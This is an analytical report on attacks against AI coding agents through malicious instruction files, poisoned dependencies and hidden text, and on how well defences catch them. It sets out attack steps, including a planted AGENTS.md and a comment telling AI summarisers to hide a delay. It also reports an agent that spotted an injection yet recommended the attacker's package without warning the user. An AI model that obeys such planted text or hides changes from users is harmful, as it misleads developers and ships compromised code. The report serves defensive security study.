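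Liu, Hsu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested three sizes of the same model and optimised the attack for each. On one set of tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder included the attacker's package in its code 90% of the time, the 14-billion version 94% and the 32-billion version 100%. On a set drawn from popular Stack Overflow questions, the rates were 32%, 52% and 62%. Judging by the percentages, each rate is based on only about 20 to 30 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. All three models are also old now.

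Broader studies of indirect prompt injection don't show this pattern:

- Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted instructions in files, terminal output and other material that 19 models met while working on a computer. The correlation between the attack's success and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a general exam for language models, was −0.28. This means that stronger models were slightly less vulnerable, but with 19 models a correlation this weak could easily be chance.
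- Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only a weak relationship to capability.
- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, also found little or no consistent relationship.

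These results don't necessarily contradict the finding on rules files, because the attacks try to make the model do different things. In the competition, for example, participants planted text in emails, web pages and code to try to get the agent to do something its user would clearly not want. A model can refuse that and still do its job. But it is normal for a rules file to say which package to use, so a model that follows instructions well is more exposed unless it has learned to recognise that the particular instruction is suspicious.

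Greater capability can probably make a model either more or less susceptible, and a vendor's safety training can outweigh that effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest SASR of the four combinations in the hardest test, even though it is a strong model. But the researchers didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any other agent program, so Claude Code may be the reason for the low SASR. Among the six agent programs themselves, capability and susceptibility were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.19).

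### What Claude Code did on 87 numpy tasks

Wang and colleagues examined the complete record of Claude Code's work on 87 numpy tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They call these the whole numpy set but elsewhere list 267 numpy tasks for testing, so the 87 appear to be a subset. The malicious rule was at the top of CLAUDE.md.

| What Claude Code did | Tasks | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the rule as a requirement and followed it | 22 | Attacker's package |
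| Recognised the rule as an attack and followed it anyway | 3 | Attacker's package |
| Followed the rule without mentioning it | 2 | Attacker's package |
| Imported the attacker's package, then returned to numpy when the import failed | 33 | Real package |
| Became suspicious of the rule and refused | 16 | Real package |
| Used numpy without mentioning the rule | 11 | Real package |

The attack succeeded in 27 of the 87 tasks (31%), and all 27 programs also ran the hidden code. Claude Code resisted outright less often than this rate suggests, because it first wrote the malicious import in 60 tasks (69%) and dropped it in 33 of those only after an error.

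The test setup partly caused the error. The attacker's package was on the local registry, but nobody had installed it. When Python couldn't find it, Claude Code didn't try to install it. In the published example, Claude Code treated the error as evidence that the package didn't exist, and only then described the rule as a probable prompt injection. If a colleague had already installed the package, the import would have worked, and no error would have prompted Claude Code to look at the rule again. The success rate could then have been as high as 69%.

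Claude Code recognised the attack and still complied in only three tasks, but these cases matter to anyone who relies on an agent to warn them. In the published example, Claude Code identified the injection in its reasoning and planned to tell the user, but then told the user to install `numpy_hl` without mentioning the problem.

The 16 refusals could harm the attacker more than the 11 quiet ones. In both published examples, Claude Code told the developer that the rule was a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that a project depends on). In one, it also recommended checking the rest of CLAUDE.md. A developer who gets such a warning can delete the file and report it to the site that hosts it.

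Suppose a developer keeps using the file for numpy tasks and removes it at the first warning, and each task independently has the same chances as in the table. If only the 16 refusals produce warnings, the chance that the attack succeeds before the first one is 27/(27 + 16), or 63%. If the 33 failed imports also produce warnings, it is 27/(27 + 16 + 33), or 36%. Even on Claude Code, a developer who kept using the file could easily end up with the malicious package before learning that something was wrong.

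### What an attacker would still need

Wang and colleagues ran every agent in its autonomous mode, without the confirmation steps that could have hindered the attack. With those steps on, a developer might have to approve the command that installs the package, and would see its name. The name also appears in the finished code, usually near the top of the file, but `numpy_hl` is easy to overlook.

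The local registry also simplified the attack, because the malicious package did not have to survive on the real PyPI. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI, and nobody reviews a first upload, according to Churilov, but keeping a malicious package there is harder. Churilov found at least 23 model-suggested package names that attackers had used for malware before the registries removed it. After a removal, the rule would still lead agents to import the package, but the import would fail, much as it did in Claude Code's 33 tasks.

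The attacker also needs developers to adopt the file, and neither study of package swapping tested how many would. Malicious files of this general kind do exist. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 98,380 shared skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. That figure covers all kinds of malicious skill, so it doesn't show how many swap packages.

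A less conspicuous name might make the attack more effective. In one published refusal, Claude Code objected that `numpy_hl` isn't a legitimate package, and Wang and colleagues used the same suffix for all ten copies. Liu, Hsu and colleagues compared several names for a copy of requests, a package for fetching web pages. As in the ImportSnare tests, a misspelled name did badly with a plain recommendation, succeeding at most 14% of the time. After optimisation, the same misspelling succeeded 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

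The attacker still has to include the name in some form that a model can recover. Liu, Hsu and colleagues tried six levels of disguise. Simple tricks such as splitting the name into pieces made little difference, but the attack's success rate fell to zero when they removed the name or obscured it heavily. Even so, automatic detectors of prompt injection did poorly on PackHallu's files.

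## Instruction files planted by a dependency or a website

An agent loads an instruction file from wherever it normally looks, regardless of who put it there, so an attacker doesn't need the developer to install a malicious one. Any program running on the developer's machine may be able to write one into a project, and a website can save one to the Downloads folder.

### A Go library that writes an AGENTS.md

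NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them, planted a file through a dependency, which is a package that a project relies on. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the team describes a tiny program in the language Go that prints "Hello, World!" with the help of a library. The researchers wrote the library themselves and made it malicious. The attack on OpenAI's Codex then went as follows:

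1. The developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex starts the task in a new, isolated environment.
2. The library's code runs and looks for an environment variable that marks a Codex environment. On an ordinary computer it finds none and behaves normally, so a developer who tries the library there sees nothing odd.
3. In Codex's environment, the library writes an AGENTS.md into the project folder.
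4. Codex reads the file and follows its instructions, which are to add a five-minute delay to the program.
5. Codex submits the change as a pull request, with a summary that leaves out the delay.

The main function of the finished program looked like this, with the planted comment described in words:

```go
func main() {
	// (a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the next line)
	time.Sleep(5 * time.Minute)
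	result := echo.Echo("Hello, World!")
	fmt.Println(result)
}
```

The published library writes the file only when the program calls one of its functions, so something had to run the program first, perhaps Codex checking its own work. NVIDIA says step 2 happens during the build, but Go doesn't normally run a library's code when it downloads or compiles it. The attack is easier with npm, the JavaScript package registry, because a package there can run commands as soon as someone installs it.

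The program still prints the old greeting because the planted instructions told Codex to ignore the developer's request and submit only the delay. The result therefore doesn't fully meet the definition of corrupted code, which must also do the requested job. Anyone who ran the program would notice the five-minute wait. An attacker could presumably ask for both the new greeting and a subtler flaw, but NVIDIA doesn't describe such a test. The post gives no success rate, number of attempts or model version, and the test took place before July 2025, so it shows only that the attack worked on Codex at that time.

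### Why Codex followed the file and the summary omitted the delay

Codex is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, and the file's name and location didn't show that a library had just written it. According to OpenAI's 2026 account of how Codex builds its prompt, instruction files and the typed request have the same role, "user". If the 2025 version did the same, the role labels did not mark the developer's request as higher priority than the file.

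That left the wording to determine which instructions the model followed. The developer had typed one short request, while the planted file held several sections of numbered rules that claimed to override the user's prompt and redefined the whole task as adding the delay. The rules that Wang and colleagues found by automated search have the same tone. NVIDIA didn't test a milder version, so it isn't clear how much of this language the attack needed.

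The attackers used two methods to keep the delay out of the pull-request summary. The planted file told Codex to base the pull request's title and description on the developer's original request and never mention the delay. It also told Codex to add the comment shown in the code above. NVIDIA explains that a summarisation agent writes the summary and reads the changed code, including the comment. The comment therefore works as a second prompt injection, even if the agent never sees AGENTS.md.

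NVIDIA concludes that the summarisation model was susceptible to instructions in comments. That may well be true, but the researchers used both methods at once. Without a run that left out the comment, we can't tell whether the summariser followed it or repeated an account from which Codex had already omitted the delay.

Neither method hid the delay from someone who read the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed. The comment would have drawn attention to the delay. The attack relied on a developer approving the pull request based on its summary.

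### OpenAI's reply, and how well it holds up

NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025. On 24 July OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change was visible in the diff. NVIDIA answered that an AI-assisted attack can adapt to its target and that manual review of diffs has limits. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't add significant risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs (services that run a language model on request) already allow, and it planned no changes.

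NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and it is as far as access is concerned. A library that can write AGENTS.md is already running the attacker's code. It could have put the five-minute delay in its own function, with the same effect on the program and without an agent. It could also have edited the project's source files directly. If the finished product includes the library, the attacker's code runs there too.

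The mention of inference APIs seems to answer NVIDIA's point about adaptation. A malicious library can't easily insert a convincing flaw into code its author has never seen, but it could send that code to a language model to generate one. NVIDIA had switched off the agent's internet access, which would have blocked such a call while the agent was working. The library instead used the model that was already there, by writing a text file.

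The comparison with an ordinary dependency is weaker once the harm is in the project's own source code. If a team discovers that a library is malicious and removes it, any delay inside the library goes too, but a delay that Codex wrote into the main program stays, and the team has no obvious reason to look for it. The planted AGENTS.md may have disappeared by the time the team removes the library, because Codex ran the task in a temporary environment and the project's version control wasn't tracking the file.

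By corrupting a project's source code, a malicious package can also affect people who never receive the package itself. Many projects use some packages only for testing and don't ship them to customers, but one of these packages could still plant a weakness in the code that is shipped.

A library that edited the source directly would gain both of these advantages without an agent. Codex adds the ability to fit a change to unfamiliar code and write the description that the reviewer sees. The project's history would then show a change that the developer had requested from Codex, much as INSEC leaves a developer's name on the flawed line. How much this helps an attacker depends on how closely people read diffs. A five-minute delay is a poor test of that because it is easy to spot. An unsafe database query in a large change would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's position.

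Attackers already publish many malicious dependencies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a campaign called TrapDoor, which began on 22 May 2026, published more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions across three registries. Its targets included developers working on AI. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes an earlier campaign whose npm packages had names resembling those of popular packages such as `claude-code`.

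### An AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder

The security company Forever Security found an instruction file that a real attacker appears to have written. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), the company published its report, "Markdown Is the New Executable", on 22 October 2026. Forever's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package called `function-color`. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

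Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the fullest account of the file, which was aimed at Codex, ran to 13 KB and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The researchers think the length and dull tone helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Wang and colleagues also found that a plain request worked badly, but they solved this by using emphatic orders instead of a dull tone.

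The researchers reproduced the attack on Codex. They then wrote a different one for Claude Code, to see whether the problem went beyond one product:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The AGENTS.md from the customer's computer | A CLAUDE.md written by the researchers |
| Change to the agent's settings | Adds a tool server that runs the attacker's command | Sends the agent's requests to the attacker's server |
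| Immediate harm | Codex installs the malicious package | The attacker receives the user's login token |
| Reported success rate | Over 90% | About 50% |

The two rates don't measure resistance to the same attack. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code was much harder to fool, and that the attack that worked on it presented the new address as a company's internal gateway. It applies the 50% rate to the settings change, while Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* applies it to the whole chain, which ends with the attacker's server sending commands for Claude Code to run. Neither report gives the number of attempts. In most of the tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. They ran the malicious package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

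Both attacks outlast the task that triggers them. Codex changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions would run the attacker's command in any project. The Claude Code attack takes full effect the next time someone starts the agent in the same folder, when the attacker's server can pose as the model. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code in the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent that immediately connected through their server.

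#### Where the file came from

Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised website.

The assumption is plausible. Clubic explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads to this folder without asking where to put them, so a web page can add a file without a click. The technology news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a demonstration page saved a file with harmless contents. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but an AGENTS.md is plain text and triggers no such check. The demonstration shows only that a website could have delivered the customer's file. It might instead have come from an archive the customer unpacked or from another program.

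An instruction file in the Downloads folder has no effect until someone starts an agent there. About half of Forever's customers do so at least occasionally, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that folder. These customers may not be typical of other developers. The risk on Claude Code may also extend beyond sessions started in Downloads, because Claude Code loads instruction files from the folders above its working folder. Someone who unpacks a project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder could load a CLAUDE.md that a website had left in Downloads.

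#### What the case does and doesn't establish

The AGENTS.md made an agent install software, but neither it nor the researchers' file for Claude Code corrupted generated code. The evidence that a real attacker was involved comes from Forever, which sells protection against this kind of attack and whose own product detected the AGENTS.md. BleepingComputer independently checked only how a page can save a file. The package is better documented, since other people had publicly identified the campaign behind it and npm has removed it.

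Help Net Security quotes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. Weizman and Samet argue that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Cursor and GitHub gave a similar answer about the Rules File Backdoor, leaving users responsible for the risk.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers a separate Forever study, in which a malicious project could read files elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined those reports because their products prompt developers to say whether they trust a project folder. Weizman replied that everybody clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise.

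Trust prompts work particularly badly for the Downloads folder. According to Help Net Security, Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in an untrusted folder, but it trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. A developer who trusted the folder in March based that decision on what it contained then, but the trust also covers a file that arrives in October.

### Instruction files used by other attackers

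Researchers have published many demonstrations of malicious instruction files. In one, Prompt Security used a project's AGENTS.md file, which Visual Studio Code's chat included automatically, to make an agent email internal data to an outsider. Reports of attackers using such files are rarer, and the best-documented case is the Miasma worm.

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Miasma steals passwords and access keys, then uses them to add itself to more projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a wave on 3 June 2026, in which an attacker changed five projects by one maintainer within 49 seconds. The change claimed to update dependencies. It actually added a 4.3 MB malicious program and several ways to start it:

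| Tool | What the attacker added | Does a model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A rule telling the agent to run the program as part of project setup | Yes |
| Claude Code | A setting that runs it when a session starts | No |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | The same kind of setting | No |
| Visual Studio Code | A task that runs it when someone opens the folder | No |
| npm | A test command that runs it | No |

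Only the Cursor rule is an instruction file in the sense used so far. The others are ordinary settings that start the program without involving a model, so an attacker who can use one doesn't need to manipulate an agent. The attacker apparently used a rule for Cursor because they had no equally direct method there.

SafeDep found 123 infected projects with the settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, including one of Microsoft's. That figure doesn't show how many developers' agents ran the program, and SafeDep doesn't report how often the Cursor rule worked. The developers had chosen to use these projects, but not the new files. As in the Downloads case, the aim was to run malware on their machines, and the worm contained no instructions for agents to write flawed code.

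Google has found malicious instruction files but has not identified any victims. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, examined files submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. One was a skill that contained instructions to send the user's access keys to an outside address, under the pretence of maintenance, and not to mention this to the user. It had gone undetected for almost two months. They also report that skills with risky or malicious instructions have increased steadily since the start of 2026. However, a submission doesn't show that anyone used the file in an attack, and they caution that not every sample was harmful.

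Attackers also write instruction files for their own agents. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies used a CLAUDE.md file to get past Claude's refusals.

#### From hijacked settings to corrupted code

The redirection in Forever's Claude Code attack could corrupt code, because an attacker whose server responds in place of the model can choose every line the agent writes. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra consider it plausible that such a server could insert vulnerabilities into a developer's project.

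Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to outside services. One also turned off error reports and cost warnings. A developer might have installed such a file deliberately to get cheaper access to Claude. The researchers report no case in which either service altered code.

In *Post-mortem* (2026), the small software firm CodingEagles says it believes a malicious npm package used prompt injection to hijack its coding agent and spread hidden code through at least eight of its projects. The firm links the package to a North Korean campaign.

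If the account is right, a real attacker used an agent to put malicious code into a victim's source files. But nobody appears to have verified the account independently, and the agent's role is uncertain. The company also describes a script called `temp_auto_push.bat`, whose name suggests that it uploaded changes automatically, so ordinary malware could have spread the code without the agent.

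## What defences catch, and what they miss

Defenders can step in before the model reads planted text, while the agent is working, or after it has written the code. An input filter has to predict the text's effect from the text alone, while a code scanner can examine the finished program regardless of what influenced it.

### Filtering invisible characters

The simplest filter deletes characters that people can't see. Graves proposes removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences. He thinks the tokeniser is the best place to do this, because the model would then never receive the hidden text. He didn't test a filter, but deleting all tag characters would delete any message written in them. It is harder to avoid deleting characters that legitimate text needs.

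Removing every zero-width character would damage ordinary writing. Some letters in Indic scripts would no longer combine properly, and a family emoji would split into separate people. A coding agent could also save the damage to disk. If it received a file of Malayalam translations without the zero-width joiners, it might write the file back without them.

Graves therefore recommends a narrower filter for the patterns that hidden messages use. But each new method of hiding text needs a new rule. For example, a filter for tag characters and zero-width binary would miss the variation selectors that Gao and colleagues used.

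GitHub's May 2025 warning leaves the hidden characters in place. GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows them, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. This helps a maintainer reviewing a rules file on the website, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the characters in a copy of the project. The announcement also mentions only files, whereas the hidden text that changed Jules's code was in an issue.

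GitHub also hides HTML comments from readers, and Nakibly and Babo tested the effect of removing them. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and replayed them against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, but no model carried out any after the researchers stripped out the HTML comments. They counted any attack a model carried out, whatever its goal, so the results don't show how often hidden comments corrupt code.

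Stripping HTML comments also has a drawback, because it would remove notes that some projects use to coordinate their own AI agents. Such notes made up two-thirds of the hidden texts for AI agents that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments.

### Cleaning code before the model reads it

Filters for hidden text can't stop XOXO, which only renames something in visible code. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a program that looks for text with a suspicious influence on the model, whether or not it contains an instruction. It divides code into comments, names, pieces of quoted text and blocks with little connection to the rest of the program, then applies three checks:

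1. **Patterns.** It looks for typical injection phrases, invisible characters and unusual punctuation.
2. **Improbable text.** A small language model on the defender's machine estimates how likely each token is. INSEC's mixtures of emoji and code fragments should stand out here.
3. **Influence.** The program replaces an item with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes. A large change suggests that the item was steering the model.

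CodeSentinel removes or replaces whatever it flags, but only in the copy sent to the main model.

Cheng and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really belong to an attack) and recall (the share of the attack's items that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CodeSentinel scored 0.90 on INSEC, 0.80 on XOXO and 0.80 on average over six kinds of attack. The best alternative averaged 0.70. If precision and recall were both 0.80, CodeSentinel would miss a fifth of the planted items, and a fifth of its alarms would be false. Attacks were far more common in the test data than in ordinary code, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice.

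The researchers also measured attack success on three commercial models:

| Model | Without CodeSentinel | With CodeSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |

These are overall rates for the six attacks, two of which mislead models that review code rather than write it. Still, CodeSentinel stopped about two-thirds or more of the attacks that would have succeeded. It also lowered pass@1 on MBPP, a set of ordinary programming tasks, by 6.2 percentage points. Developers would face that drop in accuracy on every request, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

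Protection may be weaker in practice. INSEC's malicious extension adds its comment just before the request leaves the editor, so a cleaner that runs earlier would miss it, and the completion service might have to do the cleaning itself. When the model is completing code, the third check measures only the next token, but a renaming might cause a mistake many tokens later. CodeSentinel analyses the structure of program code, so it isn't designed for a bug report or an AGENTS.md written in ordinary English.

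### Injection detectors on rules files

Detectors for ordinary text already exist, and Wang and colleagues tested five of them on rules files. They collected 100 benign files from public repositories and made a malicious copy of each by inserting a PackHallu rule at the top. The detectors work in different ways:

- **ProtectAI-DeBERTa** and Meta's **PromptGuard** are small classifiers trained to recognise injections.
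- **DataSentinel** asks a model to repeat a secret key while reading the file, and raises an alarm if the file distracts the model from doing so.
- **PromptArmor** asks a language model, here GPT-5, whether the file contains an injection.
- **PIShield** examines the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it reads the file.

The first two columns of figures below are the test results. The last column is a calculation for a collection in which one file in 1,000 is malicious.

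| Detector | Malicious files missed | False alarms on benign files | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% | 1.1% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% | 0.3% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% | 0.2% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% | 0.7% |

#### Why these files are hard to classify

Most detectors look for instructions where there should be only data, but a benign rules file also consists of instructions. Wang and colleagues say this is why PromptArmor raised many false alarms. Its error rates in earlier tests were below 1%, according to Maloyan and Namiot, so good results on other kinds of text are weak evidence that a detector will work on rules files.

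A rule may not contain the information a detector needs. For example, `numpy_hl` could be a company's own version of numpy or an attacker's copy, depending on who published it, and a detector can't determine that from the rules file.

A malicious rule can also look like sound advice on program design. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested three agent set-ups on 36 tasks in C and C++, where a missing check can cause a memory error. In the instruction files written for the test, the researchers argued that internal code should trust the data it receives, because only the component that first accepts the data should check it. They avoided words such as "security" and "attack". Many real projects check data only where it enters, so a detector that flagged such advice would also flag legitimate files.

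#### Why most alarms would be false

PIShield has perhaps the best balance of the five, but its alarms would still be nearly worthless to an individual developer. Suppose it scans 1,000 rules files, one of them malicious:

- It catches the malicious file 79% of the time, an average of 0.79 real alarms.
- It flags 11% of the 999 benign files, or about 110 false alarms.
- The share of real alarms is 0.79 / (0.79 + 109.89), or about 0.7%.

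A developer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore them. The same detector might still be useful to a marketplace operator. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a reviewer could read only the 111 or so that the detector flagged and have a 79% chance that the malicious file was among them, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

PIShield's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. A test on 100 benign files is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

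The assumed rate of one malicious file in 1,000 is not especially low. The check of shared skills described earlier confirmed about one in 630 as malicious. At that rate, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 1.1%. Attacks are much rarer in GitHub's issues, pull requests and comments, where Nakibly and Babo found one in 3.3 million, though they counted only hidden text. If its error rates were the same there, PIShield would raise more than 400,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

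Simple keyword filters also raise false alarms. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. The false alarms included 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 tests of filters and detectors.

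#### Attackers who adapt to the detector

PackHallu searches for rules that influence an agent, without optimising them to evade detection. An attacker who also had access to the detector could keep rewriting a rule until it passed.

Maloyan and Namiot's survey cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers adapted their prompt injections to the detector they faced. PromptGuard reportedly missed fewer than 3% of attacks before this, but adapted attacks succeeded 91% of the time. For Protect AI's detector, the rate rose from below 5% to 93%, and even the most resistant of the six detectors listed failed 78% of the time. Elsewhere, the survey puts the lowest success rate in these tests above 90%, which conflicts with the 78% figure, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The tests weren't specific to coding, but an attacker can adapt a rules file to a detector in the same way.

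### Training models to rank instructions

Training can also teach a model to rank the user's instructions above text from tools. Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections, and warn that the figure comes from the company's own benchmark. They also cite SecAlign, a training method that reduced attack success from 96% to 2%, but neither this result nor Anthropic's measures corrupted code.

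This training works best when a planted instruction conflicts with the user's. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agents still act on tool output when no instruction covers it, for example by carrying out the steps suggested in an error message. Many attacks on code also avoid conflicting with the user's instructions. A developer who asks for a working search function hasn't said anything about the flawed example that the agent copies, and a request to fix a reported bug seems to include every requirement in the report.

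Instruction files are also a problem because the model receives them as instructions. An agent trained to rank instructions above tool output will give more weight to a planted AGENTS.md than to the project's own code, which it reads through a tool.

The stale-files study suggests adding a sentence to the developer's personal instruction file that tells the model to follow existing code when the project's instruction file contradicts it. This is meant to deal with outdated files, not malicious ones. It might help against a package swap in a project that already imports numpy, but it wouldn't help in a new program, which has no existing code to follow.

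#### Security reminders

Another approach is to tell the agent to watch for attacks. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of agents working in poisoned repositories, security rules made agents raise more alerts but didn't consistently reduce the attack success rate. Agents often raised the alert during or after running the malicious payload. The researchers conclude that the program around the model has to block the action when the model raises an alert.

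A late warning is more useful against corrupted code than against a malicious command, since the developer can still discard the code. But the agent has to give the warning. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code detected the package swap and still recommended the malicious package.

Specific advice seems to work better than a general reminder. Asking agents to avoid vulnerabilities barely affected NameTrap. CodeGuarder, which gives advice chosen for the task, halved the success of poisoned examples on Qwen but helped less on Code Llama. The attacks and models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

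### Approval prompts and labels of origin

An agent program can also ask the developer before doing something risky. Maloyan and Namiot warn that too many prompts cause approval fatigue, and propose four levels of control:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Reading files in the project | None |
| Writing files in the project | An entry in an activity log |
| Running commands, using the network or reaching other projects | The developer's approval |
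| Reading passwords or changing the system | Blocked |

Corrupted code mostly falls under the second level, because the agent only has to write a file it was supposed to write. The developer would get a prompt when the agent installed an attacker's package, but not when it joined a visitor's name into a database query. Prompts for every edit would be tiring, and the developer would still have to spot the flaw.

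Stricter isolation has the same limit. Maloyan and Namiot cite CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that controls what an agent may do, as solving 77% of the tasks in a general agent benchmark with provable security. Such a system can stop a hijacked agent from emailing a password, but it has no obvious way to stop the agent from writing an unsafe query into a file the developer asked it to edit.

Prompts to trust a project folder appear before the agent loads the instruction file, but the user's decision can still apply after the folder's contents have changed, as in the Downloads folder case.

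Labelling where text came from could better inform both the agent and the developer. Maloyan and Namiot propose recording which inputs influenced each output. Someone who found a strange script in a web page could then trace it to the rules file. A label could also have shown that NVIDIA's planted AGENTS.md came from a library, not from the project's team.

Maloyan and Namiot also recommend digital signatures for agents' tools, but note that a signature identifies the publisher and doesn't show what the publisher intends. A signature on a shared rules file would have the same limitation. These proposals come from a survey that included no experiments, so it isn't clear how many attacks they would stop.

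### Tests and static analysis

Checks on the finished code can catch a weakness however the attacker caused it. Some attack studies make these checks look better than they are, because the researchers used them to define success. INSEC counted a completion as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it, and XOXO counted a vulnerability attack as successful only if the program failed a security test. A development team running the same checks would have caught all of these. But the researchers knew which weakness to expect, while a team has to look for all kinds at once and sort through false alarms.

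Static analysis did much worse on SWEADV's patches. Researchers judged the success of those attacks by other means, and Bandit flagged at most 13.2% of the successful ones.

Running both Bandit and the project's own tests would still miss most of the vulnerable patches. About 64 of every 100 vulnerable patches by GPT-5-Mini passed the tests, and about 56 would pass both checks if Bandit flagged the same share of the patches that passed the tests as of those that failed.

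Security tests are more useful against common mistakes, such as the unsafe customer lookup, than against a hidden trigger like SWExploit's, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. A reviewer or analyser has to find the dangerous operation in the code itself to catch this kind of attack.

### Approved packages, pinned versions and integrity checks

A program can check packages against an approved list without having to interpret language. If `numpy_hl` isn't on the list, the program can block it however persuasive the rules file is. None of the package-swapping studies tested such a list, but Wang and colleagues' test of Claude Code gives some indirect evidence, since the agent returned to numpy in 33 of 87 tasks after the malicious import failed. A company registry that offered only approved packages would also have made the import fail in the 27 successful attacks.

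The agent might still look for packages elsewhere. Bagmar and Saraf found that nearly all the agents they tested would install packages from untrusted sources, so the company would also have to block those sources. A list of approved packages also doesn't prevent insecure code that uses only those packages, which is what most of the other attacks produce.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies, which means specifying the exact version of each package. A project that does this won't automatically receive a malicious update to a library it already uses. Pinning wouldn't have stopped NVIDIA's own attack if the project had pinned the malicious version, and it doesn't stop an agent from adding a new package.

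NVIDIA also recommends protecting AGENTS.md with security software and monitoring files for unexpected changes, but gives no test results for these measures. They could have caught the planted file if the software had watched for new files as well as altered ones and had run inside the temporary environment where Codex was working. They wouldn't catch a malicious rules file that a team had chosen to install, because the team would have approved that version as correct.

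### Human review

The last check is usually a person, and a small study suggests that people easily overlook planted instructions. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, gave 15 participants three README files each. The files contained visible instructions that would lead an agent to send private data to an attacker. None of the participants identified them in any of the 45 reviews:

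| Response | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| No comment on anything abnormal | 53.3% |
| Comments on grammar or odd wording only | 40% |
| A vague sense that something was inappropriate | 6.6% |

The researchers asked participants to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal to make the README clearer or more complete, because they wanted to see what people would notice without a warning. The result therefore doesn't show how well a security reviewer would do. All 15 participants came from one European university. With so small a sample, the true share of similar people who would notice could be as high as about 18%. The study was also about data leaks, not insecure code, and the participants read documentation rather than a patch.

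Some language models did much better than people on the same kind of file. When asked whether a README was safe, GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of those with planted instructions and none of the benign ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only 30% of the files with planted instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none. The comparison with people is unfair, because the researchers asked the models about safety and the people about clarity. The rates also appear to come from about ten files of each type.

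When the malicious instruction was on a linked page, GPT-4o's rate fell to 30% and o3's to 10%, probably because they could judge only the README. Agents do follow such links. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, the attack succeeded in about 91% of tests when the instruction was two links away. A scanner therefore has to check each page as the agent opens it.

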